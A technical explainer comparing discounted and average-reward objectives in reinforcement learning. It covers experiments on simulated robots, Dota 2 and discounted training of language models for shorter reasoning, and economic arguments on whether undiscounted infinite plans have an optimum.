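Centering is only suitable for tasks that never end. If a system loses one point for each step it takes in a maze until it finds the exit, subtracting the average reward makes every reward zero, so wandering forever scores the same as leaving.

### Results with larger systems

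In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested centering on 15 simulated-robot tasks with four widely used deep-learning methods. The average improvements, relative to a policy that acts at random, were 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC figure comes almost entirely from one swimming task, which improved by 2,273%. The average over the other 14 tasks was 7%. On six Atari games, DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, improved by about 11%. Centering therefore seems to add little computation and to improve performance fairly reliably, though usually modestly.

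Results on the larger tasks also weaken the claim that γ affects only the speed of learning. Even with centering, long-run performance fell as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without it. One likely reason is that centering removes the offset shared by all states but not the noise from distant rewards, which grows as γ rises.

Researchers have also built fully undiscounted deep methods. Wan and colleagues cite four papers from 2021 to 2024 that introduced average-reward versions of popular methods and reported better results than the discounted originals on simulated robots. The researchers were testing their own methods, so the comparisons may somewhat favor them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) cites a further example, *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), by Adamczyk and colleagues.

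### Falling over for a higher average

Counting all reward forever can produce behavior that the designer didn't expect. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run in two ways. In the episodic version, reward stopped counting when the robot fell. In the continuing version, the robot lost 10 points for a fall, then went back to the start and carried on. The learners still used a discount in both versions, but Wan and colleagues judged the results by average reward. With the SAC algorithm, the robot trained in the continuing version earned 8.0 points a step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while the one trained in the episodic version earned 6.2 points a step and fell about 1.4 times.

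*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes a one-legged robot with the same problem and calls its reward function "faulty". Diving forward, falling and starting again gave a higher average reward than hopping, because a dive is faster. Penalizing each fall by 500 points and removing a constant reward brought the robot's performance up to that of ordinary episodic training.

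These policies did achieve a higher average reward, because the designer had set the penalty for falling too low. The designer has to choose that penalty in an average-reward task, whereas in an episodic task it is implicit because nothing after the fall counts. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty in the humanoid task from 1 point to 100, SAC's falls dropped from about 215 to 2, and its reward before subtracting the penalties hardly changed.

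### What a long-run average ignores

A more basic objection is that average reward is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this an obvious fact and a problem. A system that wastes its first million steps and then earns a point a step has the same average, 1, as one that earns a point a step from the beginning.

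A designer can use bias to break such ties, as Blackwell-optimal policies do, but the average still takes absolute priority. Suppose a policy gives up a million points now to raise its average by a millionth of a point per step. It still ranks higher, even though it needs a trillion steps to recover the loss, which is more than 3,000 years for a robot that acts ten times a second. Few designers would agree with that ranking, though they might well accept it if the robot recovered the loss in a week.

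The same indifference means that exploration need not lower the long-run average reward. In his 2002 paper, Hutter sketches a system that runs for m steps, acts at random for about m^(2/3) of them, and then follows the best policy given what it has learned. If m is a million, about 10,000 steps are random, or 1% of the total. As m grows, this share shrinks towards zero, so the average reward approaches that of a fully informed system.

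### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Hutter's exploration argument works only if the system can recover from its random actions. Wan and colleagues similarly use only weakly communicating environments, as defined in the previous section, for their tasks without resets. They write that without this property no algorithm can guarantee a good policy, because the robot may enter a bad state and never get out. They left the one-legged robot out of those tasks because it can't stand up after a fall.

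Real environments often lack this property, and Hutter himself gives the example of losing an arm. The identity J = g/(1−γ) is also less useful in such environments, because the long-run average can depend on where the robot starts, as with the two halls behind one-way doors. The designer again has to decide how much each starting point counts.

Being able to return in theory may not be enough either. In one task, a humanoid had to stand up from the floor. It could reach every position from every other, but the learners still got stuck in poor ones for long periods. When the simulator occasionally moved the robot back to its starting position at random, SAC's improvement over random behavior roughly tripled.

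This is a serious problem for the theory of average reward, but it doesn't favor a constant discount. A discounted learner can fall into the same traps, and it has less reason to avoid them. At γ = 0.99, losing one point per step forever, starting 1,000 steps from now, counts as a total loss of about 0.004 points. Under average reward, it counts as a full point per step. Average reward therefore protects far better against permanent losses the system can foresee, though neither objective protects against those it can discover only by trying.

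### A horizon that grows with age

In 2006, Hutter returned to discounts whose horizon lengthens with time, such as the 1/k² weights from his 2002 paper. A closely related set of weights is easier to work with, and gives the reward at step t a weight of

1/(t(t+1)) = 1/t − 1/(t+1)

These weights sum to 1/t from step t onwards, because all the other terms cancel. The total from step 1 is therefore 1, so the score of an endless task stays finite. The weights from step 2t onwards sum to 1/(2t), so at step t, half the remaining weight lies within the next t steps.

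| Age in steps | Half the weight lies within: γ = 0.99 | Half the weight lies within: 1/(t(t+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 1,000 | 69 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 69 steps | 1,000,000 steps |

Hutter compares the agent's growing horizon to that of people, who at age k rarely plan more than another k years ahead. This growth doesn't make the agent change its plans, because each time step's weight is fixed from the start. As the agent ages, past steps drop out of the sum, but the relative weights of future steps stay the same.

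He then asks how this kind of score relates to average reward. To make scores at different ages comparable, he divides the weighted sum of future rewards by the remaining weight:

V(t) = t × Σ over k ≥ t of r(k)/(k(k+1))

His main result is that if V(t) and the average reward since step 1 both converge as the agent ages, they converge to the same limit. This holds for any bounded rewards and any weights that have a finite sum and never increase. It doesn't require an MDP or that the agent can return to earlier states.

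Either limit can fail to exist, however, and which one fails depends on how fast the horizon grows. Suppose an agent earns 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for three, 0 for four and so on. Its average settles at one half. Under a constant γ, its score swings between almost 0 and almost 1 forever, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the score settles at one half, like the average. If each run is instead twice as long as the one before, the average keeps swinging between one third and two thirds, but the score still settles at one half under a discount whose horizon grows faster than the agent's age, such as 1/(t × (ln t)²). Between slower and faster growth, when the horizon grows in proportion to age, the score settles if and only if the average does.

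The growing horizon therefore agrees with average reward late in life, provided both limits exist, but it still counts the early steps and weights them heavily. The first step carries half of the total weight, and the first million carry 99.9999%. Suppose a new agent can take one point immediately and nothing ever again, or nothing now and 0.9 points at every later step. The first option scores 0.5 and the second 0.45, so the agent takes the single point and receives no further reward as its horizon grows.

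A designer can prevent this by setting the starting age to t = 1,000, which makes the second option about 900 times better. But choosing a starting age means choosing a timescale, and Hutter recommends these weights partly because they don't require anyone to choose one.

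## What the discount costs in trained systems

Most designers choose a timescale by fixing γ before training starts. Researchers can measure how much reward this choice loses by training the same program at several discount factors and scoring each result by its undiscounted reward. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that researchers usually judge trained programs this way already, by adding up the reward over runs of fixed length.

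The measured loss in performance from discounting varies widely. It is small when pursuing near-term rewards also leads towards distant ones, and larger when it leads away from them. Removing the discount can reduce performance more than keeping it, unless the designer also changes the training method.

### A peak just below one

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They used TD3, a standard deep-learning method, with discount factors (γ) from 0.9 to 1 and five training runs at each setting. The undiscounted score was highest at about γ = 0.99, where it averaged roughly 3,200. At lower values the robot did not plan far enough ahead. At higher values the score fell because learning became unstable, although according to Blackwell's theorem it should have kept rising or leveled off.

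The best setting had an effective horizon of 100 steps, a tenth of the length of the task. Hopping is repetitive, so a gait that works well for the next 100 steps will probably work well for 1,000. Performance falls above 0.99 because TD3 handles noisy estimates of distant reward poorly, and a better learner might not show the same drop.

Dewanto and Gallagher's grid-navigation runs, described earlier, had a milder version of this problem. Their program kept its estimates in a table, and values of γ above the critical one only slowed it down. For three small endless problems, they also mapped the discounted score and the average reward of policies with two adjustable parameters, at many settings of both. The two maps peaked at the same settings when γ was near or above the critical value. When γ was well below it, the settings with the best average reward were only a local peak of the discounted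 score. A program that got stuck there would therefore do better by the designer's standard than one that searched further and found the highest discounted score.

### Changing the reward instead of the discount

Because TD3 failed above γ = 0.99, Tessler and Mannor kept the discount and changed the reward. They wanted a substitute reward for which maximizing the discounted total would lead to the policy with the highest undiscounted total of the original reward.

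Such a reward always exists in a task of fixed length, because dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discount. But at γ = 0.99 this multiplies a reward near step 1,000 by about 23,000, which brings back the noise that the discount removed. A more useful substitute rewards the program early for reaching a state from which it can collect a lot of reward later. Calculating that early reward exactly requires the values of the best policy, which the designer doesn't have, so Tessler and Mannor's program learns the substitute from experience. It compares recorded stretches of behavior up to 100 steps long and adjusts the substitute reward until the stretch with the higher undiscounted total also has the higher discounted total.

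In the first experiment, a robot on a small grid loses one point per step until it reaches a wall, but only half a point per step in a puddle in the middle. The best route scores −6.5, but when the discount factor γ is below about 0.7, the robot stays in the puddle and scores −11. With a suitable substitute reward, even a robot that considers only the next step takes the best route.

On Hopper, the learned reward improved the average score at every discount factor up to 0.99. At 0.99, the score rose from about 3,200 to about 3,400, or 6%. This suggests that discounting was lowering the robot's score even at the best discount factor, although there were only five runs and the new reward may also have been easier to learn from. The learned reward did not fix the instability above 0.99, and training with it took considerably more computing power.

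### Tasks where the nearest reward misleads

Hopper has little conflict between early and late reward. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) presents three tasks with more of this conflict. In each, a simulated robot has up to 2,000 steps to drive between zones on a map that changes every run.

In the first task, the robot must visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. It earns one point per zone and, once it has visited them all, 0.01 points for every step it has left. The second task gives each zone a deadline, and the run ends if the robot misses one. In the third, visiting a zone changes its color, and the robot has to make six zones match.

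Li and colleagues trained PPO, a policy-gradient method, with γ at 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. The designers' goal was undiscounted reward, but on all three tasks, training with the lower values produced more of it than training for it directly with γ = 1.

The reason was noise. When Li and colleagues ran the same policy repeatedly from the same start, the variance of the total reward rose steeply with the length of the run without discounting, but stayed fairly low at γ = 0.99. The totals from the start of a long run are the noisiest, so they can dominate training and make the estimates for other states less accurate.

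Li and colleagues therefore changed PPO to predict both the average total and how much the total varies, and to learn more cautiously where the variation is large. They also built a two-level system in which one program picks the next zone and another drives there. The average undiscounted scores were as follows.

| Method | Visit all zones | Zones with deadlines | Match colors |
|---|---|---|---|
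| PPO, γ = 0.99 | 23.48 | 14.15 | 16.45 |
| Modified PPO, γ = 1 | 23.36 | 16.19 | 16.33 |
| Two-level system, γ = 1 for choosing zones | 24.24 | 21.95 | 18.95 |

The first two rows give the better estimate of how much the discount lowers the score, because the two methods are otherwise similar. Without the discount, the score was 14% higher on the task with deadlines and almost the same on the other two. PPO at γ = 0.99 generally needed less experience to learn.

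The policies' behavior on the deadline task explains the difference. On one map, two zones were about to expire when the run began. Policies trained without a discount went straight to those two. Policies trained at γ = 0.99 went to the nearest zone first, and most soon missed a deadline and failed.

In the first task, the discount removes most of the reason to finish quickly. If every run visited all 15 zones, a score of 23.48 means that the robot finished with about 848 steps left and earned a bonus of 8.48 points, over a third of the total. But the bonus arrives after about 1,152 steps, so at γ = 0.99 it is worth less than 0.0001 points at the start of a run. The robot visited the first few zones quickly, often left outlying ones until last, and took longer overall than the two-level system.

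Li and colleagues also scored the finished policies with the discount. On the deadline task, PPO then scored 1.12 and the two-level system 0.91, even though PPO earned far less undiscounted reward. PPO had learned the discounted task well, so poor learning alone can't explain its low undiscounted score there. On the color task, the two-level system scored higher on both measures, so the discount can't be the only cause of PPO's shortfall.

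The two-level system also suggests another way to deal with a long horizon. Its upper program needs only about 15 decisions to visit 15 zones, compared with more than 1,000 for a program that controls every movement. Li and colleagues trained it without a discount and saw none of PPO's instability. But they had specified zones as the units for planning. General-purpose versions, which had to learn their own longer actions, did no better than ordinary PPO. If a designer knows how to divide a task into larger steps, doing so may work better than shortening the horizon.

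### A fourteen-minute horizon in Dota 2

OpenAI Five showed in 2019 that a large system could learn with a much longer horizon than Hopper's 100 steps. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes and that the system chose an action roughly every seventh of a second, or about 20,000 times per game.

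OpenAI raised the discount factor γ while training its Dota 2 system. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the value as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. The effective horizon was therefore 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes of play, and a reward just under ten minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one. At the start of a typical game, the final victory kept about 4% of its weight, whereas it would have kept effectively none at γ = 0.99.

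The系统's designers wanted to maximize its chance of winning, but they also rewarded it for events such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues report that these extra rewards were important for successful training. The system learned from stretches of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, rather than whole games, and used its own estimate of how well the game would go from there to account for anything later.

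Scale probably helped too. Each update to the system averaged over as many as three million steps of play, which reduces the noise that a long horizon brings. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. We can't tell from these matches how a lower γ would have affected its play, but they show that the limit Tessler and Mannor found at 0.99 is specific to their method and task, and that a designer with enough data and suitable rewards can go well beyond it.

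### The best discount factor depends on where the rewards are

In 2026, Samiei and colleagues compared ten discount factors, from 0.5 to 1, on small grid tasks. Each factor had roughly twice the effective horizon of the one before. Their program stored its estimates in a table, so neural network errors could not affect the results. The following settings earned the most undiscounted reward.

| Task | Step limit | Best effective horizon |
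|---|---|---|
| Collect 40 items | 5,000 | 16 to 32 steps |
| Reach a distant goal while avoiding lava | 2,500 | 32 to 512 steps |
| Reach a large prize before it disappears, then collect eight small ones | 6,250 | 128 steps |

The best horizon was far shorter than the task each time, and it seems to depend more on how far apart the rewards are than on how long the run lasts. A horizon of about 16 steps did best when the 40 items lay in two tight clusters, and one of about 32 did best when they were more scattered. Larger discount factors also did better when each cluster held two items instead of 20.

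The undiscounted setting, γ = 1, was not among the best on any of the three tasks. On the second, a likely reason is that the program's table recorded its position and direction but not the time remaining. The goal is worth 40 points whether the program reaches it at step 50 or step 2,400, so at γ = 1 wandering does not appear to reduce the return until time runs out. A discount makes reaching the goal sooner worth more. Including the time remaining in the state, as Li and colleagues did, would also let the program respond to the deadline.

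Samiei and colleagues then built a program that adjusts its own horizon. It learns a separate set of values for each of the ten discount factors, and a small network determines how much weight each set gets in each state. The program adjusts these weights using an undiscounted measure of error. In a test that ran through the three tasks one after another, it earned between 36 and 40 of the 40 available points per run, comparable to the scores with the best fixed discount factors.

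In the third task, the program always learned to reach the large prize, worth 36 points, but it was less reliable at collecting the small ones. In about half the training runs, on that task it gave most weight to discount factors that had done worse when used alone. The designers reset its learning rate and amount of exploration whenever the task changed, so although the program chose its horizon without help, it did not have to detect that the task had changed.

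### Training language models to reason

Many language models now learn to solve math and coding problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a checking program gives one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. Each step is one token, a word or part of a word.

This training doesn't need a discount to keep totals finite, because the answer has a maximum length and the reward comes only once. At γ = 1, the expected total is the probability of a correct answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this undiscounted version as its baseline and mentions that popular training software, such as ByteDance's verl library, lets users add a discount. Neither fact shows which settings the largest AI developers use, especially for long tasks in which a model takes many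 actions.

In such a task, it matters a great deal whether the discount applies to each token or to each turn (one round of writing and acting). Suppose an agent works for 200 turns and writes 500 tokens in each, for 100,000 tokens in all. A reward at the end keeps the following share of its weight.

| γ | Discount per turn | Discount per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | effectively zero |
| 0.9999 | 98% | 0.005% |
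| 0.999999 | 99.98% | 90% |

Whether the discount applies per token or per turn also changes the agent's incentives. With a per-token discount, the agent can reach the reward in fewer tokens by reasoning less before it acts. If the discount applies per turn instead, it can reason at any length without penalty but gains by fitting more work into each turn.

Ayoub and colleagues use a discount to make answers shorter. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, but don't discount a separate reward for putting the answer in the required format. An earlier version discounted the whole response, which lowered accuracy by about half a point to one point on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In that version, the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers to save tokens.

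To see why this need not reduce accuracy, let p be the probability that the model answers correctly and L the average length of its correct answers. If the discount covers every step before the last, the expected reward for γ close to 1 is approximately

p × [ 1 − (1−γ)(L − 1) ]

The second term in the bracket shrinks as γ approaches 1, so differences in accuracy eventually outweigh differences in length. Among equally accurate policies, the one with the shortest correct answers scores highest. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy is as accurate as any the model can express and has the shortest correct answers among policies of that accuracy. This holds even if the model can't express every possible policy, provided the number it can express is finite.

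### Shorter answers with similar accuracy

They tested the method on four models using GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In the table, each arrow points from the result without a discount to the result with one.

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 | 22% |
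| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 | 21% |
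| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 | 14% |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. The larger gains in accuracy are less certain because they come from small sets of contest problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to between one and two more correct answers.

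The way Ayoub and colleagues chose γ favors this outcome. For each model, they tried several values and, among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy during training, reported the one with the shortest answers. They also had the discounted models write more answers during training where necessary, because shorter answers would otherwise have given them less text to learn from. The results therefore show what a carefully chosen discount can achieve, and a designer who picked γ by convention might do worse.

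### Where accuracy starts to fall

A heavier discount eventually favors short answers that are more often wrong. Suppose a model can use a quick method that takes 50 tokens and is right 80% of the time, or a careful one that takes 300 tokens and is right 90% of the time. The careful method scores higher only if γ^250 is above 8/9, so γ must be above about 0.9995. This threshold, called the critical discount factor, differs between models and questions. Ayoub and colleagues suggest finding a usable value by trial, lowering γ until accuracy in training begins to drop.

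They examined the drop with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, setting 1−γ to zero, 1 × 10⁻⁷, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. Heavier discounts reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy. They explain the loss of accuracy as the model giving up correct answers for shorter ones.

But these discounts are too small for the objective itself to explain a noticeable loss. Answers could be at most 1,536 tokens long, and even at the heaviest discount a correct answer of that length keeps 99.92% of its reward. A policy that was optimal for the discounted reward would therefore be at most 0.08 percentage points less accurate on the training questions than the most accurate policy available.

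The training method is a more likely cause. In its usual form, GRPO compares the answers to each question with one another and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If every answer in a group is correct, the only differences in reward are tiny ones due to length, and the division makes them much larger. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model that changes too quickly may learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they penalize it for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. Training may therefore favor short answers more strongly than the designer's choice of γ implies.

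### A discount that partly reflects a real cost

This discount is partly inherent, unlike those on Hopper and the zone tasks, because longer answers use more computing power and memory and make users wait longer. Even a designer who could train the model perfectly would prefer shorter answers, because running the model would still cost money. If 1,000 tokens cost a tenth of what a correct answer is worth, each token costs one ten-thousandth of that value, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.9999.

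The discount doesn't exactly match the cost of running the model. Ayoub and colleagues choose γ based on how much they can discount before accuracy suffers, not on the price of a token. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so the discount gives the model no reason to cut short an attempt that will fail. A fixed penalty per token would, and it would also reflect the cost of running the model more accurately.

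### Tests that end

All these tasks have a known end or keep restarting. Hopper's runs stop after 1,000 steps, the zone-visiting robot's runs stop after 2,000, and Ayoub and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens. Dota 2 has no fixed length, but a game ends when one side loses its base. Dewanto and Gallagher's navigation task restarts each time the program finishes, and they scored it by average reward.

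A fixed end makes it possible to measure undiscounted reward, but the measurement leaves out everything after it. If a way of hopping damaged the robot so badly that it could never move after step 1,000, the score would not change.

No test covers the whole period that matters for an open-ended goal. These experiments are therefore good evidence of how much a discount hurts performance within a run of known length, but weak evidence of how much it does when the goal has no end. They also don't test whether a trained system keeps its training horizon when it faces a longer task.

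## Whether an undiscounted future has a best plan

Without a discount, a goal with no time limit may have no best plan, and more data or computing power can't fix that. Defenders of an instrumental discount can therefore argue that it doesn't distort the long-run goal, because without the discount a planner has nothing definite to aim for.

Blackwell's theorem shows that any MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is best for the long run. The argument that an undiscounted future has no best plan can still apply to problems with infinitely many possibilities. Economists have worked on such problems since 1928 and have found good ways to compare endless plans. But even if a planner can rank every pair of plans, every plan may have a better alternative.

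### A button that pays more for waiting

Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step n earns 1 − 1/n points. Pressing earns nothing at the first step, 0.5 points at the second and 0.99 at the hundredth. Without a discount, waiting one more step always earns more, so there is no best step to press the button. An agent that always waits for more points never presses it and earns nothing.

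With a discount, waiting from step n to step n+1 is worthwhile only if

γ × (1 − 1/(n+1)) > 1 − 1/n

which simplifies to n² < 1/(1−γ). The agent therefore presses at the first step that is at least 1/√(1−γ), roughly the square root of its effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon | Step at which the agent presses | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.97 |
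| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

For every γ below 1, there is a best step at which to press. As γ approaches 1, that step gets later without limit, so the plans approach never pressing, which is the worst plan available. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because the state has to record the step number, so there are infinitely many states. If the payment stopped rising at step 1,000, the problem would be finite, and no plan would beat pressing at that step.

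An agent that can't count steps has the same difficulty if it can act at random. If it presses with a 1% chance at each step, it earns about 0.95 points on average. With a 0.1% chance it earns about 0.993, but if it never presses, it earns nothing.

The discount gives the planner a plan, but the agent presses at step 32 only because its designer chose γ = 0.999. If the button had a 0.1% chance of breaking at each step, step 32 would be the right time to press, but the discount would then be inherent. A designer without such a reason could instead set a tolerance, such as accepting any plan within 0.01 points of the upper limit, which would let the agent press at step 100. The tolerance is also the designer's choice, but it directly limits how much reward the plan gives up.

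### A go player who never stops taking lessons

The same problem arises when reward never stops. Suppose a go player plans to play forever, gaining a point for each win and losing one for each loss. A slow game takes an hour, and he wins 70% of them. A quick game takes 20 minutes, and he wins 60%. His total is infinite either way, but quick play earns an average of 0.6 points an hour and slow play 0.4, so he can choose between them by average reward.

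He can also take go lessons. Each course costs 50 points, keeps him away from the coffee shop for a week, and turns 1% of his losses into wins. If he normally plays quickly for 40 hours a week, he earns 24 points a week, so the first course costs him 74 points in total. It raises his weekly income by 0.96 points, which repays the cost in about 77 weeks. Later courses add less, because he has fewer losses left to convert, but each still raises his income permanently for a finite cost. He should therefore always take another course before he starts playing. But if he always does, he never plays and loses 50 points a week forever.

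After k courses, his weekly income is 120 − 96 × 0.99^k. With a weekly discount, he stops taking courses when the next one would no longer repay its cost.

| Weekly γ | Courses taken | Weekly income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 | 35 |
| 0.999 | 182 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 403 | 118 |
| 0.99999 | 631 | 119.8 |

Average reward does have a best plan here, but the player has to keep taking lessons, at longer and longer intervals. Suppose he takes them in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and plays in all the others. By week 10,000 he has taken lessons in 1% of the weeks, and that share keeps shrinking, along with his losses. His long-run average is 120 points a week, the most any plan could achieve.

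However, average reward is the same for this schedule and a much slower one that also reaches 120. Comparing the running totals separates them, but then no plan is best. Whenever a week of play comes just before a week of lessons, swapping the two leaves him permanently ahead, because he plays that week as a stronger player. Repeating the swap moves all the lessons to the front, and adding one more course then improves any plan with a finite number of courses. The only plan these changes can't improve is to take lessons forever.

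An average-reward objective can also lack a best plan. If pressing the button at step n started a payment of 1 − 1/n at every later step, each further step of delay would raise the long-run average, but no plan would reach the upper limit of 1.

### Ramsey's shortfall

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, met the problem of infinite totals in 1928 when he asked how much a nation should save. He refused on moral grounds to discount later satisfaction, so he needed another way to get a finite score. He assumed that satisfaction has an upper limit and added up how far each period falls short of it. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, write a version of this score as

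Σ (uₜ − ū)

where uₜ is the satisfaction at time t and ū is the upper limit. The best plan is the one whose sum is closest to zero.

In the two-state problem from the first section, the best policy falls short by a total of 1.25 points and the lazy policy by 10, so their biases are −1.25 and −10.

The method works only if a plan approaches the upper limit quickly enough. A shortfall of 1/t² at step t adds up to about 1.64, but a shortfall of 1/t adds up to infinity. Chichilnisky and colleagues expect plans with a finite shortfall to be rare. The go player has no such plan. His upper limit is 120 points a week, and every week of lessons falls 170 points short of it, so endless lessons give an infinite shortfall. If he stops after any finite number of lessons, he falls short by a fixed amount every week from then on, which also adds up to infinity. With the button, every press has a finite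 shortfall, 1/n, but there is no smallest one.

### Koopmans, Diamond and equal treatment

Koopmans wrote his 1960 axioms to define impatience precisely. In a passage that Chichilnisky and colleagues quote, he called it a "surprising result" that the axioms already implied some impatience. Kenneth Arrow later summarized the argument that a ranking of endless plans must display impatience if it is continuous (roughly, similar plans have similar ranks) and sensitive (improving one period and worsening none makes a plan better). *Treating the Future Equally* quotes Koopmans's explanation that "there is not enough room in the set of real numbers" to label every level of satisfaction.

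Peter Diamond (1965) showed that continuity and sensitivity conflict with equal treatment, the requirement that swapping the rewards of any two periods leaves a plan equally good. The proof is short for a strong form of continuity, which requires that if successive plans match a given plan for longer and longer, their scores approach that plan's score. Let plan n give one point at step n and nothing at any other time. Under equal treatment, all these plans have the same score. For its first n−1 steps, plan n matches the plan that never gives any points, so by continuity the scores approach that plan's score. Since the scores are all the same, they must equal it. A point is then worth no more than nothing, which contradicts sensitivity.

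A discounted score avoids the contradiction because γⁿ shrinks to zero. However, this form of continuity nearly assumes the conclusion, since it requires events to matter less and less the later they occur. Anyone who rejects discounting therefore has reason to reject this form of continuity too.

Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score, continuous or not, can satisfy both sensitivity and equal treatment for all endless plans. Svensson had shown in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both, but Zame and Lauwers later showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly. Any ranking satisfying both that a designer could write down therefore leaves some pairs of plans unranked. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) traces these results.

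These results cover every conceivable stream of rewards, but a planner only has to compare the streams its own problem can produce. The results therefore don't show that a particular undiscounted problem lacks a best plan. Arrow, who credited the idea to Koopmans, gave an example that comes closer to showing this. The first generation can invest some of its income, and each unit it invests gives later generations α units per period forever. Without time preference, investing more is always better, up to the generation's entire income.

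Suppose each generation's income is 1, α is 0.05, and satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, so that consuming nothing is infinitely bad. With a discount factor of γ per generation, the best share to invest is

γ − (1−γ)/α

when that number is positive. The share is 16% at γ = 0.96, 79% at 0.99 and 97.9% at 0.999. It approaches 100%, which is the one choice that the first generation can't survive. If consuming nothing were only finitely bad, investing everything would be the best plan, so the missing optimum depends on how the model treats that extreme. Arrow also objected to saving rates this high in themselves, but that is an objection to the best plan's demands, not to its existence. Nor did Koopmans treat discounting as unavoidable in practice, since he returned to Ramsey's undiscounted case in 1965.

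David Gale's 1967 cake-eating problem has no best plan either. Someone divides a cake over endless days, and each extra bite in a day adds less satisfaction than the last. If satisfaction is the square root of the amount eaten, equal shares over n days give a total of √n, so spreading the cake over more days is always better. With a discount factor γ, the best first slice is 1−γ² of the cake, which is about 2% at γ = 0.99 and 0.02% at 0.9999, and every slice shrinks toward zero as γ approaches 1.

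*Treating the Future Equally* defends another way to find an undiscounted plan, which is to solve the problem for a finite horizon and let the horizon grow. For the cake, this again leads to eating nothing. For the button, the best plan over N steps is to press at step N, so the limiting plan is never to press. The method can therefore work only if such problems are excluded.

### Plans that pull ahead and stay ahead

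A planner can avoid infinite totals by comparing running totals. Under the overtaking criterion, which Jonsson and Voorneveld attribute to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1965), one plan is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its running total is never lower than the other's. Gale's catching-up criterion is slightly looser and lets the running total stay behind by an amount that shrinks to zero.

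Overtaking correctly ranks the best policy above the lazy one in the two-state problem, but it can fail to find a best plan even in a small problem. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) describes one with three states, no randomness and a single choice at the start. The first action gives 2 points, and the rewards then alternate between 0 and 2. The second gives c points, and the rewards then alternate between 2 and 0. With c = 1.5, the running totals are as follows.

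| Step | First action | Second action | Lead of the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 |

The action with the higher running total never stops changing, so neither action overtakes the other. This happens for any c between 0 and 2. Average reward has the opposite fault. Both actions average one point per step, so the first is acceptable by this criterion even if c is a million. Some economists call a plan optimal if no other plan overtakes it, but by that definition both actions are optimal whenever c is between 0 and 2.

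Overtaking can also favor earlier reward when the totals are finite. For example, the stream ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on adds up to 1, and so does the same stream delayed by a step. The undelayed stream's running total is always slightly ahead, so overtaking ranks it higher, while the catching-up criterion treats the two as equal.

### Letting the discount vanish

Jonsson and Voorneveld propose limit-discounted utilitarianism, which compares two plans by subtracting the second plan's discounted score from the first's as γ approaches 1. If the difference ends up at or above zero, the first plan is at least as good. The criterion has no fixed γ, so it doesn't permanently discount a reward for coming later.

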